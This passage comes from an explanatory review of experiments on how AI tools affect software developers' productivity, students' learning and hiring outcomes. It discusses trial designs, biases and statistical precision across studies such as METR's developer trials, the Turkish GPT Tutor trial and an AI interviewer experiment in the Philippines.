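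Screen recordings suggest that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, and they reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. Becker and colleagues treat these explanations as tentative, and they expect that AI could still save a lot of time in small new projects or unfamiliar code. They warn that better models might soon reverse the result.

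### Developers felt faster than they were

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20 percent. Economists predicted a cut of 39 percent, and machine learning experts predicted 38 percent.

The developers also supplied the measured times by logging how long they spent on each task. They could do this reasonably well, and they forecast the length of individual tasks fairly accurately too. Judging how much time AI had saved was harder, because they had to imagine how long the same task would have taken without it. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may make the time seem shorter.

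Another trial shows a similar gap between measured results and developers' own reports. Thomas (2026), a German software team lead, describes it in *Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören*, a review of the evidence. For three weeks, 106 developers at a large software company worked either with or without Copilot. The number of pull requests and the time spent did not measurably change, but 84 percent reported positive changes in their daily work. The trial was too small and short to rule out a real effect.

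Surveys still produce much higher figures than trials. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower median answers, from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording, when asked how much more valuable their work had become. The answers on speed and value can both be sincere, since AI may speed up tasks that people would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for a minor dataset. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value. METR could check the public work of two of the respondents who claimed the largest gains, and judged that both had overstated them.

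Researchers need a new trial with a control group to measure how much people overestimate AI's help in 2026, because the tools have improved too much since the 2025 trial for its result to still apply.

### Why METR distrusted its second trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 and described its problems the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). The trial had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 percent less time when AI was allowed, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The newly recruited developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

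Both intervals include zero, but the researchers worried more about which developers and tasks were missing from the data. METR (2026) lists several problems.

A control group became harder to keep partly because more developers refused to take part. By late 2025 many of them were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can edit files and run tests without step-by-step instructions, and they did not want to do half their work without AI. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code now spend an average of 20 hours a week in it, so giving it up for half their tasks is a big change. Those who refuse are likely to be the ones who expect the most from AI. If they are right about how much it helps them, a trial without them underestimates the average speedup.

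Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers who did take part said they did not submit some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total time for all ten tasks by about half, from 38 hours to 19.1. If she leaves out the tenth, AI cuts the total by only 5 percent, from 18 hours to 17.1. The coin flips still give a fair comparison for the nine tasks she submitted, but that comparison reveals little about AI's effect on her work as a whole.

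Lower pay made both problems worse. METR paid $150 an hour in the first trial and $50 in the second, so developers had less reason to put up with working without AI. The difference in pay also makes the trials harder to compare, because some of the change in who took part came from lower pay rather than better tools.

Some developers left submitted tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one developer finished none of their no-AI tasks. This is a different problem because it happens after the coin flip and so undermines the comparison itself. If people tend to abandon the longest tasks, the ones they finish without AI will be unusually short, and AI will again seem to save less time than it does.

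Working with several agents at once makes time hard to measure. A developer may set an agent going and work on something unrelated until it finishes. If she logs the whole period, she counts hours of other work against the AI, and the speedup looks too small. Logging only the minutes she spent attending to the agent may leave out the time lost by interrupting her other work, which makes the speedup look too large. The problem is growing. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee.

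Hours also don't capture differences in the work. Some developers wrote more tests or documentation when they had AI, which would make AI look slower than it is for work of the same quality. Some chose different kinds of tasks because AI was good at them, which would make the time savings look more valuable than they are.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. This conclusion assumes that developers are roughly right about which tasks AI helps with most. That assumption is open to doubt, since developers in the first trial expected AI to save them time when it slowed them down. TFD's (2026) reanalysis of the second trial's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, gives the assumption some support. The speedup was 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks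 that developers had predicted would go much faster with AI. The tasks they withheld from the trial would probably have shown even larger gains. TFD also estimates a 25 percent speedup for the developer who gained most, although the largest of many noisy estimates is usually partly due to luck.

### Can researchers still find a control group?

METR is considering several other designs. It could run shorter, more intensive trials and pay more, so that fewer people refuse. It could give every participant the same tasks, which would stop people from holding tasks back but would lose the realism of developers doing their own work. Or it could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Participants would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but more people would refuse to join, and the researchers would need a larger sample because they could no longer compare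 the same developer's work with and without AI.

The other options don't use a human control group. Researchers can test what agents do on their own, improve their surveys, or study records of how people use AI. In an early attempt at the last of these, METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long each task in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff would have taken without AI. The implied speedup ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, but METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit and thinks the true gain is much lower.

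Trials may also get more expensive as AI improves, because tasks done without AI will take ever longer compared with the same tasks done with it. In August 2026, Thomas searched for randomized trials of AI coding tools and found only four, counting the three company experiments as one. All four tested tools from 2025 or earlier.

A more recent trial avoided refusals by recruiting people who had not yet adopted coding agents. Anthropic gave 400 randomly chosen researchers two months of free access to Claude Code, starting in March 2026, and surveyed them and a control group over six months (*Can coding agents accelerate social science?*, 2026). Those with access started 14 percent more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers. Six months may be too short for a new project to become a paper.

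The control group could still use AI, and a quarter of its members used it to clean data, compared with 34 percent of the people Anthropic gave free access. The gaps for data analysis and for checking the robustness of results were similarly modest. Regular use of coding agents among the social scientists surveyed doubled from 20 to 40 percent between March and October. The trial therefore measures the effect of free access to one agent when everyone can get AI elsewhere, which is likely to be smaller than the effect of having AI at all. Its results apply only to people who had not started using agents by spring 2026, and these people may benefit less than the enthusiasts who refused to join METR's trial. Anthropic sells the product it tested, though it reported no increase in papers.

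Another obstacle is that colleagues pick up new tools from one another. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft's rollout of two such agents. Engineers had more than three times the odds of trying Copilot's agent if over a quarter of the people under the same senior manager were already using it. In early 2023, the company had needed reminder emails to get more people to try Copilot. If Microsoft had randomly assigned the agents to individual engineers in 2026, much of the control group would probably have asked for them within weeks. Randomizing by division would have worked better, but a company has few divisions.

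Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore had to estimate the effect without random assignment. They found that engineers who adopted the agents merged about 24 percent more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the increase lasted for the four months of the study. These engineers already had other AI coding tools, so this is the gain from adding agents to those tools.

### More code, but how much more software?

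The largest study of recent tools also did not assign them at random. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used public GitHub data and Microsoft's internal records of AI use to follow more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026. They matched each person who adopted a tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. They considered current apparent non-users an unreliable control group because many of them use AI privately.

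The table shows how much output grew among developers who adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Output | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
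| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Besides writing code, people still have to decide what to build, review the changes and prepare a version for users. If AI speeds up coding but these other steps take as long as before, unfinished work piles up at those steps.

Demirer and colleagues express this idea in a formula. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, while people put the same effort as before into the next stage. The output of the next stage is then multiplied by

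[θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the previous stage's output, and σ measures how easily that output can replace human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21 percent. Ten times as much code raises it by 26 percent, which is about the most that any amount of code could add. The formula holds human effort at each stage fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that developers who save time writing code will spend more time reviewing it.

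The matched comparison has weaknesses that a lottery would avoid. A developer may adopt an agent because she is about to start a big project, and matching on past activity cannot account for her plans. The researchers found that adopters and their matches followed similar trends before adoption, and they ran placebo tests with non-AI coding tools. They estimate that autocomplete raised commits by 36 percent, while the randomized company experiments found an increase of 13.6 percent, with an interval from −6 to 33 percent. The estimates could differ because the company experiments covered employees of large firms, but the matching method may also overstate the gains.

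Chen and Stratton (2026) found a similar bottleneck inside companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* covers 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. The adoption dates were not random, but the researchers argue that they depended largely on how long security checks and legal approval took. After a firm adopted agents, its developers produced 23 percent more pull requests, but the number of work items it finished and put into use did not rise significantly. The data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for changes.

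In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient, but they changed in the same way among 228 developers in projects without agents, so the agents were probably not the cause. Without this control group, it would be easy to conclude that developers were trusting the agents too much. Reviews got slower in Chen and Stratton's firms, which may reflect differences between those companies and the projects Awan studied.

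These studies also measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on coding assistants and found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used five. A study that counts lines of code can reach a very different conclusion about the same tool than one that counts releases.

Even releases do not show whether anybody uses the software, so Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in some marketplaces and hardly at all in one. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any marketplace, and a larger share of new apps fail to find even a modest audience. Either many of the extra apps are not very good or people need more time to discover them, and the data cannot show which.

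## Do students learn more when they are given AI?

A school can measure how well students work with an AI tool or how well they work without it afterward, and one can improve while the other gets worse. A student who pastes her homework into a chatbot may hand in perfect answers without learning how to find them. The support and coding trials mostly measured output while people were using the tool, which is what employers pay for. Schools care more about what students can do by themselves, which has to be measured with a test taken without AI.

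In most trials so far, AI has improved the work students produce with it. On tests without AI, some groups that had been given it did clearly worse than students who never had it, some did better, and others did about the same. Much depends on whether students use AI to understand the material or to avoid the work, and on whether they use it at all.

### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of two versions of GPT-4 in the autumn of 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey. The trial ran over four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students practised problems and then took an exam without AI.

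One group practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which drew on material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only traditional resources such as textbooks. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that, compared with the control group, students with GPT Base solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly and students with GPT Tutor solved 127 percent more. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than the control group, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same.

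Practice scores alone would have made both tools look useful. Bastani and colleagues think students relied on GPT Base for answers and then struggled when they had to work alone. The hints in GPT Tutor mostly prevented this harm. Students who used it got far more practice problems right, but they did not do detectably better on the exam than students without AI.

A trial in a course on mathematical proof found a similar but less clear split. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) gave 75 students access to an AI support system earlier than 78 others. While only the early group had access, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher, after adjusting for earlier homework. On a midterm without AI, its scores were 2.47 points lower, with an interval from 5.60 lower to 0.66 higher. This doesn't establish that AI did harm, but it makes a sizeable benefit unlikely.

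### Having AI explain and having it write

Ordinary chatbots do not always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Randomly chosen students could use ChatGPT or other AI tools, and the rest could use Google, Wikipedia and the library website. Proctors watched both groups. Everyone then took a short test without any aids. A week later they took another test and wrote a second essay, both unannounced and without AI.

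About 70 percent of the students who were allowed to use AI did so. On the immediate test, the control group scored 56.3 percent, and the group with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher. Education researchers usually convert such differences into standard deviations, a measure of the typical spread of scores in a group, to compare results across different tests. This gain was 0.28 standard deviations, which is large for education. Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 randomized trials in which the median effect was 0.10.

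A week later the gain was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 times in 100, so the evidence that the gain lasted is suggestive but not strong. On the immediate test, students in the AI group were more likely to admit breaking the rules, and leaving out everyone who admitted it lowers the estimated gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

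The time limit probably helped. Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, so AI could change how students used their time but not how long they worked. At home, a student who has AI write her essay can stop after ten minutes. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which the AI users who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the loss in exam scores. AI users who took as long as other students scored just as well. However, in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) found that an AI tutor improved learning among 334 university students preparing for an exam without reducing how much they read.

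The chat logs from Middlebury suggest that how much students learned depended on how they used AI. Of those who used it, 61 percent had it explain things, 9 percent had it do the work, and 27 percent did both. Students who had it do the work handed in essays that graders rated 1.50 standard deviations above the control group's. A week later, they wrote essays without AI, which graders rated slightly below the control group's. Students who had AI explain things still scored 0.24 standard deviations above the control group on this second test.

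This comparison is weak on its own, because students chose how to use AI, and 9 percent of the users is only about seven people. Experiments that randomly steered some students towards using the same AI as a tutor provide better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six of these. In four, steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. One of the four is the Turkish trial, where students using GPT Tutor scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those using GPT Base. In one of the other two, students with a more structured tutor did no better than those with ChatGPT. In the other, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores.

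Students in the control group also overestimated the benefit, guessing that AI would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, when the estimated effect was 3.9 points. Students who had been allowed AI guessed 3.0 points, close to the estimate.

### Teacher-led lessons and optional tutors

AI tutors can only help students who use them, and usage varies widely between trials. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in 12 schools in Sierra Leone in late 2025, in which teachers built lessons around the company's AI, with consent from parents and students. Within each school and grade, a lottery assigned half of the maths classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which mostly asks students questions instead of giving them solutions. The teacher introduced a topic, pairs of students worked through it on a shared device, and the class then discussed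 what it had learned. Teachers were asked to do this in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, or 12 hours, and classes averaged about 15 hours.

Access raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations (interval 0.03 to 0.49), enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, a figure that is large partly because typical progress there is so slow. Students in the control classes improved by less than 0.01 standard deviations during the trial.

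Google also estimates that completing 12 hours raised scores by 0.38. This is close to 0.26 divided by 0.69, the share of students who reached 12 hours. The calculation assumes that a student who stopped at ten hours gained nothing from them, so 0.38 is probably too high.

Students with higher scores before the trial gained more, whereas in customer support novices gained most. A student with an average prior score gained about 0.25 standard deviations. The estimates imply that a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and a student one standard deviation below gained only about 0.06. The benefit was limited to grade 8, where it was about 0.35 standard deviations. The estimate for grade 7 was slightly negative, but that grade had only 16 classes.

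The trial tested Gemini as part of a larger package. Classes with Gemini also got devices, pair work and a new lesson structure, and a monitor in each school charged the tablets and fixed technical problems. Google attributes the result to the whole approach, including the teachers. An outside organisation wrote and scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini, which reduces the worry about a company testing its own product.

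Students in a Tennessee trial had access to an AI tutor almost every school day but mostly didn't use it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports on the two-year trial in 18 middle schools, where students who were behind in maths already had daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. Whole grades within each school were randomly assigned to treatment or control. In the treatment grades, students practised on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints but not answers. Control grades kept their usual sessions.

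Access raised maths scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. This may be because students made limited use of the tutor, Khanmigo. Message records from the second year show that almost every student tried it, but the median student sent it nothing on two-thirds of the days she practised. She messaged it in only 17 percent of the sessions in which she made a mistake. Only 14.5 percent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, that a keen student could use the technology as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way."

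In January 2026, Khan Academy set its AI tutor to open automatically, but students wrote to it no more than before. Building AI help into the exercises may work better. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found its most encouraging results on a delayed test, when AI help was part of a practice routine that required students to master each skill. Those gains were only marginally significant.

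In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, its founder, Sal Khan, stresses the Tennessee trial's larger estimate, a gain of 0.14 standard deviations from a full year of active participation. The smaller figures include students who had left the remedial sessions, often because they had caught up. By the last term, these students made up 40 percent of the sample. Oreopoulos and Low were right to keep them, because a programme that worked would move its most successful students out of the sessions, and comparing only those who stayed would understate its effect. None of these figures isolates the effect of the AI tutor, because the treated grades also got Khan Academy.

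The control groups also differed. Control classes in Sierra Leone had standard lessons, whereas in 14 of the 18 Tennessee schools at least some control students practised with other maths software. A new tool can add less when the alternative is already decent. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains.

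Comparing frequent users with everyone else can't replace random assignment. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor, among 6,000 middle school students in Arizona. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all, but the frequent users may have been more motivated.

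### Lower grades with a tutor that few students used

The University of Maryland wanted to test its own AI assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. In the autumn of 2025, classes taught by 15 of 30 instructors received it by lottery. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials that each instructor selected. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues analysed the results for 2,379 students.

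Access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations in courses where both groups taught sections. Across all courses the fall was 0.29, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Recorded participation in online course activities fell by 0.90. The estimated grade loss was more than twice as large among students who were first in their family to attend university. Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant displaced activities that help students learn.

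However, only about 15 percent of the students with access ever tried the assistant, and about 40 percent of those had only one session. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026), an education professor, argues that so little use could not plausibly cause such a large fall in grades. If the whole fall came from students who used the assistant, their grades fell by the effect of access divided by take-up, which is 0.29 ÷ 0.15, or about 1.9 standard deviations. That would take a typical student from the middle of the class to about the 3rd percentile, in many cases after one conversation.

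Something else must therefore have caused at least part of the fall. With only 15 instructors in each group, the lottery may have put more of the strict graders in the group with the assistant. Having the assistant may also have changed how instructors taught, for example if they answered fewer questions themselves. The participation measure is especially sensitive to such differences because it counts things like quizzes and discussion posts, so students will score lower if their instructor sets fewer quizzes, whatever they think of AI.

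Final grades are also a poor measure of unaided learning. They may include homework, which students in both groups could do with ChatGPT, and each instructor decides how to grade. The trial still shows that offering this assistant did not produce the hoped-for benefit. It provides little evidence about AI tutoring, since only two instructors had the assistant in its tutoring mode at the end of the term. The university is still holding off on a wider release, according to *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026).

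A larger university trial, by contrast, found that AI improved learning. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to design AI tools for their own classes. Some built coaches that made students explain their reasoning, and others built simulated businesses for students to interview. A lottery decided which classes started at once and which waited a term, as in the randomized rollouts in the first section. The researchers measured learning with exams taken without AI, usually on paper and under supervision. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59, while engagement and satisfaction did not measurably change.

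Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their classes. This is plausible, but no group in the trial received a standard chatbot, so something other than the tools' design could also explain the result. The instructors also knew whether their class had AI, which could have affected how they prepared students for the exam. Under a rule registered in advance, the researchers dropped classes whose instructor, curriculum or exams changed substantially during the study. If having AI made such changes more likely, dropping those classes could bias the comparison.

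The two university trials measure what a course tool adds to the chatbots students already have, not the effect of AI compared with no AI. Students in the control classes could open a chatbot on their own, and at Middlebury more than 80 percent of students already used AI in 2025.

### Why a trial with thousands of students can still be imprecise

Cluster randomization limits spillovers between classmates, but it costs a lot of precision. Students in one class share a teacher and a timetable, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. The thirtieth student in a class adds much less information than the first student in a new class. Researchers can estimate the loss as follows:

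effective number of students = N ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

N is the number of students, m is the average number in each randomized group, and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups. Suppose, for illustration, that ρ is 0.15. The main analysis in Sierra Leone covered 1,423 students in 48 classes, about 30 per class, so it provided as much information as roughly 270 students assigned individually. With half the students in each group, the standard error is about 2 ÷ √270, or 0.12 standard deviations, close to the 0.115 that Google reports. If the lottery had assigned students individually, the same formula would give about 0.05.

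The Maryland trial had about 79 students per instructor. With the same ρ, its 2,379 students provide as much information as fewer than 200 independent students would, so the trial could barely distinguish an effect of 0.29 from zero.

| Trial | Students | What the lottery assigned | Estimated effect (standard deviations) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury, immediate test | 211 | Individuals | +0.28 | about 0.04 to 0.52 |
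| Sierra Leone | 1,763 | 48 classes | +0.26 | 0.03 to 0.49 |
| 19 universities | 7,200 | 55 classes | +0.32 | 0.06 to 0.59 |
| Maryland, all courses | 2,379 | 30 instructors | −0.29 | just includes zero |

The Middlebury interval is an approximation based on the reported p-value. It is about as wide as the interval for the 19-university trial, although that trial had more than thirty times as many students. All three positive results are compatible with benefits ranging from tiny to very large.

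When a lottery assigns only a few groups, they can also be unbalanced from the start. In Sierra Leone, the control classes were ahead by 0.17 standard deviations before the trial. Google adjusted for earlier scores, which is the standard remedy and makes the estimate more precise. Without the adjustment, the estimate is still positive, at 0.22 with an interval of about −0.05 to 0.48, but it is no longer statistically significant.

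Assigning individual students gives narrower intervals, but dropout can still bias the result. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) assigned individual students in England who were revising for GCSE science exams, which they take at about 16. Students with an AI tutor scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than the control group, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.48. But of the 929 students who took the first test, 31 percent never took the second, and the rate was higher in the control group (33 percent) than in the tutor group (28 percent). If the control students who left were mostly struggling, the remaining ones make the control group look too strong, and the true effect is larger than 0.33. If they were mostly strong students who saw no need for another test, the true effect is smaller.

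## What have experiments in hiring found?

Hiring has clear outcomes that researchers can count, such as whether an applicant gets an offer and whether they take the job. A large recruiter makes thousands of hiring decisions a month, so a lottery can put more than ten thousand people in each group, whereas the school trials often had only a few dozen classes.

Researchers have used large randomized trials to test automated help at three points in hiring. AI interviews led to somewhat more hires, and those hires stayed in the job as often as others. Software that corrected résumés helped newcomers find work. AI-written job posts brought in more applications but no more hires. Researchers can learn much less about fairness from these trials, because testing for it requires even larger samples and a way to find out how rejected applicants would have performed.

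### An AI interviewer and a human decision

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested an AI voice agent that interviews job applicants by phone. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, a lottery divided 67,056 eligible applications into three groups. The AI interviewed 40,103 applicants, human recruiters interviewed 13,557, and the other 13,396 could choose between the two. People in natural field experiments like this one usually don't know they are taking part, which raises a question about consent.

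The AI followed the recruiters' interview guide and disclosed at the start that it was an AI. Applicants then took a 30-minute test of English and analytical skills. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
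| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| were still in the job after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |

All three differences are statistically significant. They are effects of access to the AI interviewer, because the percentages include applicants who never finished the interview. Out of every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviewer led to about 10 more offers, 10 more starts and 8 more people still in the job a month later. Only 15 percent of PSG's recruiters had forecast more offers with the AI, and 13 percent had forecast better retention.

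The gain in retention in the last row comes entirely from more people starting the job, not from the AI finding more loyal workers. Of the people who started, 82 percent were still there after a month in both groups (626 of 763 with a human interviewer, and 2,172 of 2,653 with the AI). Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that, among people who had started, those interviewed by the AI were 6 percent more likely to stay, but that figure describes everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never turned up for work.

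In an updated version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report that the productivity of new hires did not decline. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, cautions that this result is narrower than the findings on job offers and retention.

### Why did the AI interviews lead to more offers?

Jabarian and Henkel think the AI collected better information. Its interviews covered 6.8 topics on average, compared with 5.5 for human recruiters. Applicants also took more turns speaking with the AI, and in the human interviews, more turns were associated with a higher chance of an offer. Recruiters rated the AI's interviews slightly higher, at 2.01 versus 1.90 on a three-point scale.

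The lottery also changed how recruiters judged applicants. Recruiters judged the interviews they had conducted themselves, but when the AI conducted one, a recruiter judged a conversation she had taken no part in, knowing that an AI had led it. Recruiters may be more lenient about recordings than about people they have just spoken to. Having a second recruiter judge the human interviews would have separated this leniency from the effect of the AI interviewer. But leniency alone would probably have let in weaker workers, and about 8 of the 10 extra starters per 1,000 applicants stayed for a month, the same rate as other starters.

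Speed is another possible explanation. Applicants in the Philippines often apply to several recruitment companies at once, and the AI interviews took place much sooner than the human ones. A quick interview may let PSG recruit an applicant before a competitor does. This would also help explain why 10 extra offers brought 10 extra starts, when only 65 percent of offers in the human group led to a start. If speed matters a lot, some of PSG's extra hires are people its rivals would otherwise have hired.

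### What applicants preferred and reported

When applicants were offered a choice of interviewer, 78 percent of those who made one picked the AI. Convenience probably explains much of this, since the AI could interview them at any time, including straight after the invitation. The procedure may also have nudged them a little, because the AI phoned applicants who did not choose in time, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. Applicants who chose the AI had lower test scores than those who chose a person.

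Applicants were about as willing to recommend the company after an AI interview as after a human one, though they found the AI less natural to talk to. In 5 percent of the AI interviews the applicant refused to continue with an AI, and in 7 percent the system failed. Applicants' goodwill may depend partly on a person making the decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies in which applicants rejected by an AI thought better of the organization if a human manager then reviewed the decision.

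In a survey, 3.30 percent of applicants interviewed by the AI reported feeling discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 5.98 percent of those interviewed by a person. A Chicago Booth article, in which Jabarian mentions this result, presents it as a sign that the AI avoided some biases, but the evidence for that is thin. Only 14 percent of the people invited completed the survey, and the difference depends on 62 reports among 1,818 people in the AI group and 22 among 346 in the human group. (These counts give 3.4 and 6.4 percent, slightly different from the published figures.) If ten fewer people in the human group had reported discrimination, the two rates would have been about equal. Applicants also can't see how the recruiter treated anyone else, so they may feel fairly treated when they weren't, or the reverse.

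### Does a better résumé mislead employers?

The résumé trial, reported in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025), tested a much simpler tool. For five weeks in the summer of 2021, an online freelance platform randomly gave half of its 480,948 new jobseekers software that checked their profiles, which serve as résumés there. The software pointed out spelling and grammar errors and suggested clearer wording. It was not generative AI, so it did not write the profiles for them.

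Employers hired jobseekers with access to the software 8 percent more often than those in the control group, and at 10 percent higher wages. An earlier draft by the same team, van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), gives an interval of 3 to 13 percent for the effect on hiring. It also reports that jobseekers with the software did not send more applications or ask for higher pay, so employers were probably responding to the résumés themselves. Writing improved most among the people who wrote worst to begin with.

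The wage result is less certain than the hiring result. The lottery made the two groups of jobseekers alike, but the wage comparison covers only the people employers hired, and the software changed who got hired. Some of the 10 percent wage difference could come from employers hiring more people in well-paid fields, even if nobody's own wage rose.

On the signaling view, employers hired these people because good writing made them look more able than they were. Removing the errors would then hide useful information, and employers should be disappointed later. On the clarity view, a well-written résumé makes it easier to see whether the applicant suits the job, and employers should be as satisfied as before. The platform could test this because employers privately rate each worker at the end of a contract. The average rating was 8.84 out of 10 for workers who had the software and 8.835 for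 the control group.

This rules out a large fall in the average rating, but it is weak evidence about the people who got work only because of the software. With 8 percent more hires, those people make up about 8 of every 108 hired. If employers had rated them a full point lower, the average would have dropped by only about 0.07 points, which is within the interval of 0.10 points either way. The researchers calculate that they had an 80 percent chance of detecting extra hires who were 0.2 standard deviations worse. That seems optimistic, because on a ten-point scale with an average of 8.84, 0.2 standard deviations is at most about 0.6 points, and extra hires rated that much lower would reduce the overall average by less than 0.05 points.

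The trial also covered only new members of one platform, when few of their competitors had similar help. The advantage may shrink once every applicant has such help.

### More job posts, but no more hires

Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, analysed a trial on an online labour platform that offered randomly chosen employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. An earlier version, *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), describes the design. The trial covered 181,962 employers who were about to post their first job in June and July 2023. The AI wrote each draft from the employer's description of the job in a sentence or two. Three-quarters of the posts by employers with access to the tool started from an AI draft.

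Access to the AI made employers 19 percent more likely to publish a job post, and they spent 44 percent less time writing it. But the number of hires did not change, and about 5 percent of employers made a hire with or without the AI.

The two results are consistent because each post became less likely to lead to a hire. MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* reports a 15 percent fall in that likelihood, so 19 percent more posts would lead to about the same number of hires (1.19 × 0.85 ≈ 1.01). The extra posts may have come from employers who weren't serious about hiring. If none of those posts led to a hire and the others did as well as before, the success rate would fall by 16 percent (1 − 1 ÷ 1.19), close to the reported 15 percent.

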